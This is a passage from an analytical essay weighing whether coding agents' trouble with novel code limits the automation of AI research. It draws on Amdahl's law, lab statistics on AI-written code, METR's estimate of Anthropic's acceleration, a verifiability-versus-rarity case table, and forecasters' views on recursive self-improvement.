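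A direct test would use a method published after a model's training data ended. The agent would get a correct, self-contained implementation and install it in two programs that do the same job, one conventional and one arranged as unusually as nanochat. Hidden tests would cover training and text generation to catch mistakes like the one with RoPE. Because the method and the job stay the same, a lower success rate in the unusual program would show how much harder it is to fit the method into unusual code.

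## Whether weakness on new code would slow the automation of AI research

In the October 2025 interview, Patel turned Karpathy's complaint about nanochat into an argument about the future of AI. Many people who expect superintelligence soon think it will come from AI that automates AI research. They see Claude Code build a whole CRUD application (a program that mostly creates, reads, updates and deletes records) and imagine a million such agents inside OpenAI or DeepMind, all looking for small improvements to neural networks. Patel observed that Karpathy had just described this as the work agents are worst at. Karpathy agreed and said it was why his own timelines were longer. In steps, the argument runs:

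1. Agents are worst at code that nobody has written before.
2. AI research consists of such code.
3. So AI will speed up AI research less than its skill at ordinary software suggests.

The conclusion leaves room for a large speedup. How large depends on the share of research that is routine, which a formula called Amdahl's law makes precise. If agents do a share r of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

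overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − r) + r/s)

If agents did routine work ten times as fast but didn't speed up the rest, research that is half routine would go 1.8 times as fast, and research that is 90% routine would go 5.3 times as fast. Infinitely fast agents would raise these figures only to 2 and 10.

### How much of the work is routine

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, divides building a model into engineering (writing the code, running the infrastructure and overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results). Much of the engineering has precedent. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic argues that most research is incremental too. Ideas like the Transformer,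 the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and in between people scale something up, see what breaks and fix it.

The second premise is therefore too strong. But a small amount of new code can matter more than a large amount of routine code. Suppose a team tests a new kind of attention. The method takes 12 lines, and the settings, logging, tests and plots take 400. If a person writes the method and an agent writes the rest, the agent has written 97% of the code, but it hasn't written the new method, which is the part Karpathy was talking about.

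The best-known figure for how much code AI writes doesn't show who wrote the difficult parts. Anthropic said in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae's October 2026 article *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. In May, the figure was more than 80% of merged code. Both figures are Anthropic's own counts. Agents also tend to write more lines than people for the same job. If they write twice as many, 90% of the lines is only about 82% of the work.

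Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculated that, under all the standard economic models used, the increase would mean coding agents more than double a researcher's total output, though others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, which the studies of bloat give reason to doubt.

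Tasks offer a more direct measure than lines of code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research and development AI performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude rated it on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By this estimate, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. At least 90% of the work was rated collaborative or higher, and none was rated fully autonomous.

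The growth is remarkable, but Anthropic's own model did the rating. Written records may also miss some of the thinking behind a new direction, because people often work it out in conversation. And 26% is compatible with Patel's argument if most of the new code is in the other 74%.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic measured different things, so their figures can differ without conflicting. Decrypt reported in October 2026, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google, like Anthropic, assessed its own changes. When an engineer directs an agent that writes all the code, the change counts toward both Anthropic's 90% and Google's 88%.

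Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although some parts were becoming automated. Seven weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Both statements may be right, because AI could do much of this work without yet making the whole process faster.

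### METR's estimate of the acceleration

The figures so far cover what agents do, but METR tried to measure whether the research itself had sped up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, until 29 October, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

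The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025.

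Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

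Even so, a doubling is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of Patel's argument. If agents could contribute nothing to the new parts of AI research, and those parts determined how fast the research progressed, its speed should have stayed about the same no matter how much routine code the agents wrote.

The weaker reading holds up better. Infobae's report on the filing puts daily code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level, while progress only doubled. But this gap has an explanation that doesn't involve new code. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that models improve through both better methods and more training compute. Suppose each normally contributes half. If compute keeps its old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

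½ + 3 × ½ = 2

Researchers also need compute for their experiments. In a simple model where labor and experiment compute matter equally, progress in methods is proportional to √(labor × compute), so tripling it through labor alone requires 3² = 9 times as much labor. Cotra gives a range of four to nine, and about ten once the easiest ideas are gone. Anthropic staff informally reported about twelve. On this account, even if researchers worked ten times as fast, including on new code, overall progress would only double.

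Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with faster researchers has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. In his model, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labor alone multiplies progress by 1.46, and doubling compute alone multiplies it by 1.37. Counting the extra compute separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. That would make Patel's argument more plausible, but the result comes from a model rather than a measurement of what Anthropic bought.

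### Rare work and work that is hard to check

A month after the interview, Karpathy himself proposed an alternative to the first premise. In a November 2025 post quoted by Willison, he observed that people can get programs they could never write by hand by specifying an objective and using training to search for a network that meets it. He concluded that verifiability is the best predictor of what AI will do well, because a model can practice any task that a computer can score. In April 2026 he used this to explain why a coding agent could restructure a whole code base while ChatGPT's voice mode answered simple questions badly. He also attributed the gap to labs putting more people on coding because companies pay more for it.

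An automatic check helps again after training, when the agent is at work. Suppose an agent writes a common program correctly in 50% of attempts and a rare one in only 5%. If it can make 100 independent attempts and a perfect check picks out any correct one, its chance of success on the rare program is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

If the agent can't check its work, it has to submit a single attempt, which still has a 5% chance of being right. If it can, the low success rate mainly means that it needs more attempts. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so checking helps less than this suggests, and it doesn't help at all if the agent can't find the answer.

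Anthropic's internal tests show how quickly models improve when their work can be checked well. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness tests. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

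The strongest case for the verifiability account comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a proof is a program. Lean's kernel, a small piece of software, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. People need to confirm that the final theorem states the Riemann hypothesis, but they don't have to read the whole proof. The Lean community certified it the next day, after several independent checks.

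Mathematicians had looked for a proof for 167 years, so no training set can have contained this one. If newness were what stops agents, a result like this should have been among the last they reached. But Claude didn't work alone. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, also from November, quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". A mathematician chose the problem and the initial direction, and Lean can't check those choices.

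Lean also doesn't check whether a proof is concise. Five days later, someone posted a 76,000-line version, which outside computer checks also confirmed. The original was more than 200 times as long, although the two may rely on existing libraries to different degrees. Karpathy could not have used a program that long to teach students.

### Sorting the cases

Twelve cases can show whether rarity or ease of checking better predicts coding agents' success. A case is "rare" if the code, the language or the method had few precedents, and "easy to check" if an automatic test or score captured most of what people wanted.

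| Case | Precedent | Checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanochat's Rust tokenizer | Common | Easy | Worked |
| C compiler built by sixteen agents | Common | Easy | Worked |
| MenuGen's payments | Common | Hard | Failed |
| Patches judged by project maintainers | Common | Hard | About half rejected |
| Problems in esoteric languages | Rare | Easy | Best agents solved nearly all |
| Autoresearch on nanochat | Rare | Easy | Worked |
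| Training out undesirable behaviors | Rare | Easy | Beat human researchers |
| Riemann hypothesis | Rare | Easy | Proved, with human guidance |
| Epoch AI's search for a training method | Rare | Easy | Failed |
| Nanochat's main code, October 2025 | Rare | Hard | Failed |
| Simplifying microGPT | Rare | Hard | Failed |
| Two unpublished research questions | Rare | Hard | Reviewers rejected both papers |

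Predicting success only where checking was easy would have been right in eleven cases, counting the maintainers' verdict as a failure. Predicting success only where the work was common would have been right in six, no better than chance.

The difference is less clear than the table makes it look, because the cases were chosen for being well known, not at random, and whoever sorts them already knows the results. Sorting the one exception differently would make the rule fit all twelve cases. Epoch AI's agents got an automatic score, but the score was noisy and each training run was expensive, so someone could label that work "hard to check". The labs also train hardest on work that is easy to check, so the table can't separate the effect of checking from the effect of investment.

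Rarity also has an effect of its own. Agents did worse on disguised versions of familiar projects even though the tests stayed the same, and Kimi K2.5 failed nearly all the Shakespeare problems that GPT-5.4 xhigh solved with the same interpreter. A good check is therefore not enough for a weaker agent. Stronger agents lose less when the code is unfamiliar, but some strong models from 2026 failed on work that is hard to check.

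If the main limit is the difficulty of checking work, Patel's argument needs a different first premise and applies to a different part of AI research. Writing new code for a faster training program is then no longer the obstacle, because the code can be checked by measuring its running time and validation loss. It remains difficult to choose the question, decide whether an unclear result means anything, and know when to give up an approach. Anthropic lists much the same skills as areas where people are still ahead.

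Models may also be getting better at choosing the next step in research. Anthropic collected 129 moments from January to March 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed models each session up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, these results don't show that the models have better judgment than researchers. The improvement between models is more informative, though it depends on a judge from the same model family.

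Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic also rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. This doesn't necessarily count against the verifiability account, because an open-ended task can still have a result that is easy to check. In Anthropic's example, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the debugging flag responsible in about two hours. Claude had no instructions for finding the cause, but the result could be checked by seeing whether the jobs still crashed.

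### What forecasters and researchers expect

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, the scenario Patel had in mind when he asked Karpathy about an explosion. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the forecasters thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a great deal. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given only even odds of its arriving before 2029. In the update, the forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

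The forecast rests mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab, so it shares that estimate's weaknesses. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, and some well-informed people had expected a much smaller speedup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's assessment as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is close, and moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. He argues that a doubling without a compute bottleneck rules out the view that compute was already the limit, but that compute could still become the limit later.

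Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also from November 2026, they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks, and they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. Kapoor also worked on the study in which reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers. A test listed on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page that month supports the three researchers' view. Epoch gave six models real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. METR's main measure of acceleration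 was Anthropic's version of that index.

The disagreement is largely about whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers what the most likely technical reason would be if superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036. Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, suggested that models might become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or a training environment but never generalize properly to real work. He thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some generalization. Charlie O'Neill, of Baseten, wondered how far the current combination of transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best learning system a chip could run.

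John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said that each new model amazes people, then starts to feel dumb after a month or so. He thinks models catch up with people in some areas, but the work still gets stuck where the models have worse judgment or can't check themselves well enough. As a result, a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive. Karpathy accepted a similar conclusion in 2025, but Schulman reaches his without assuming that agents can't write new code.
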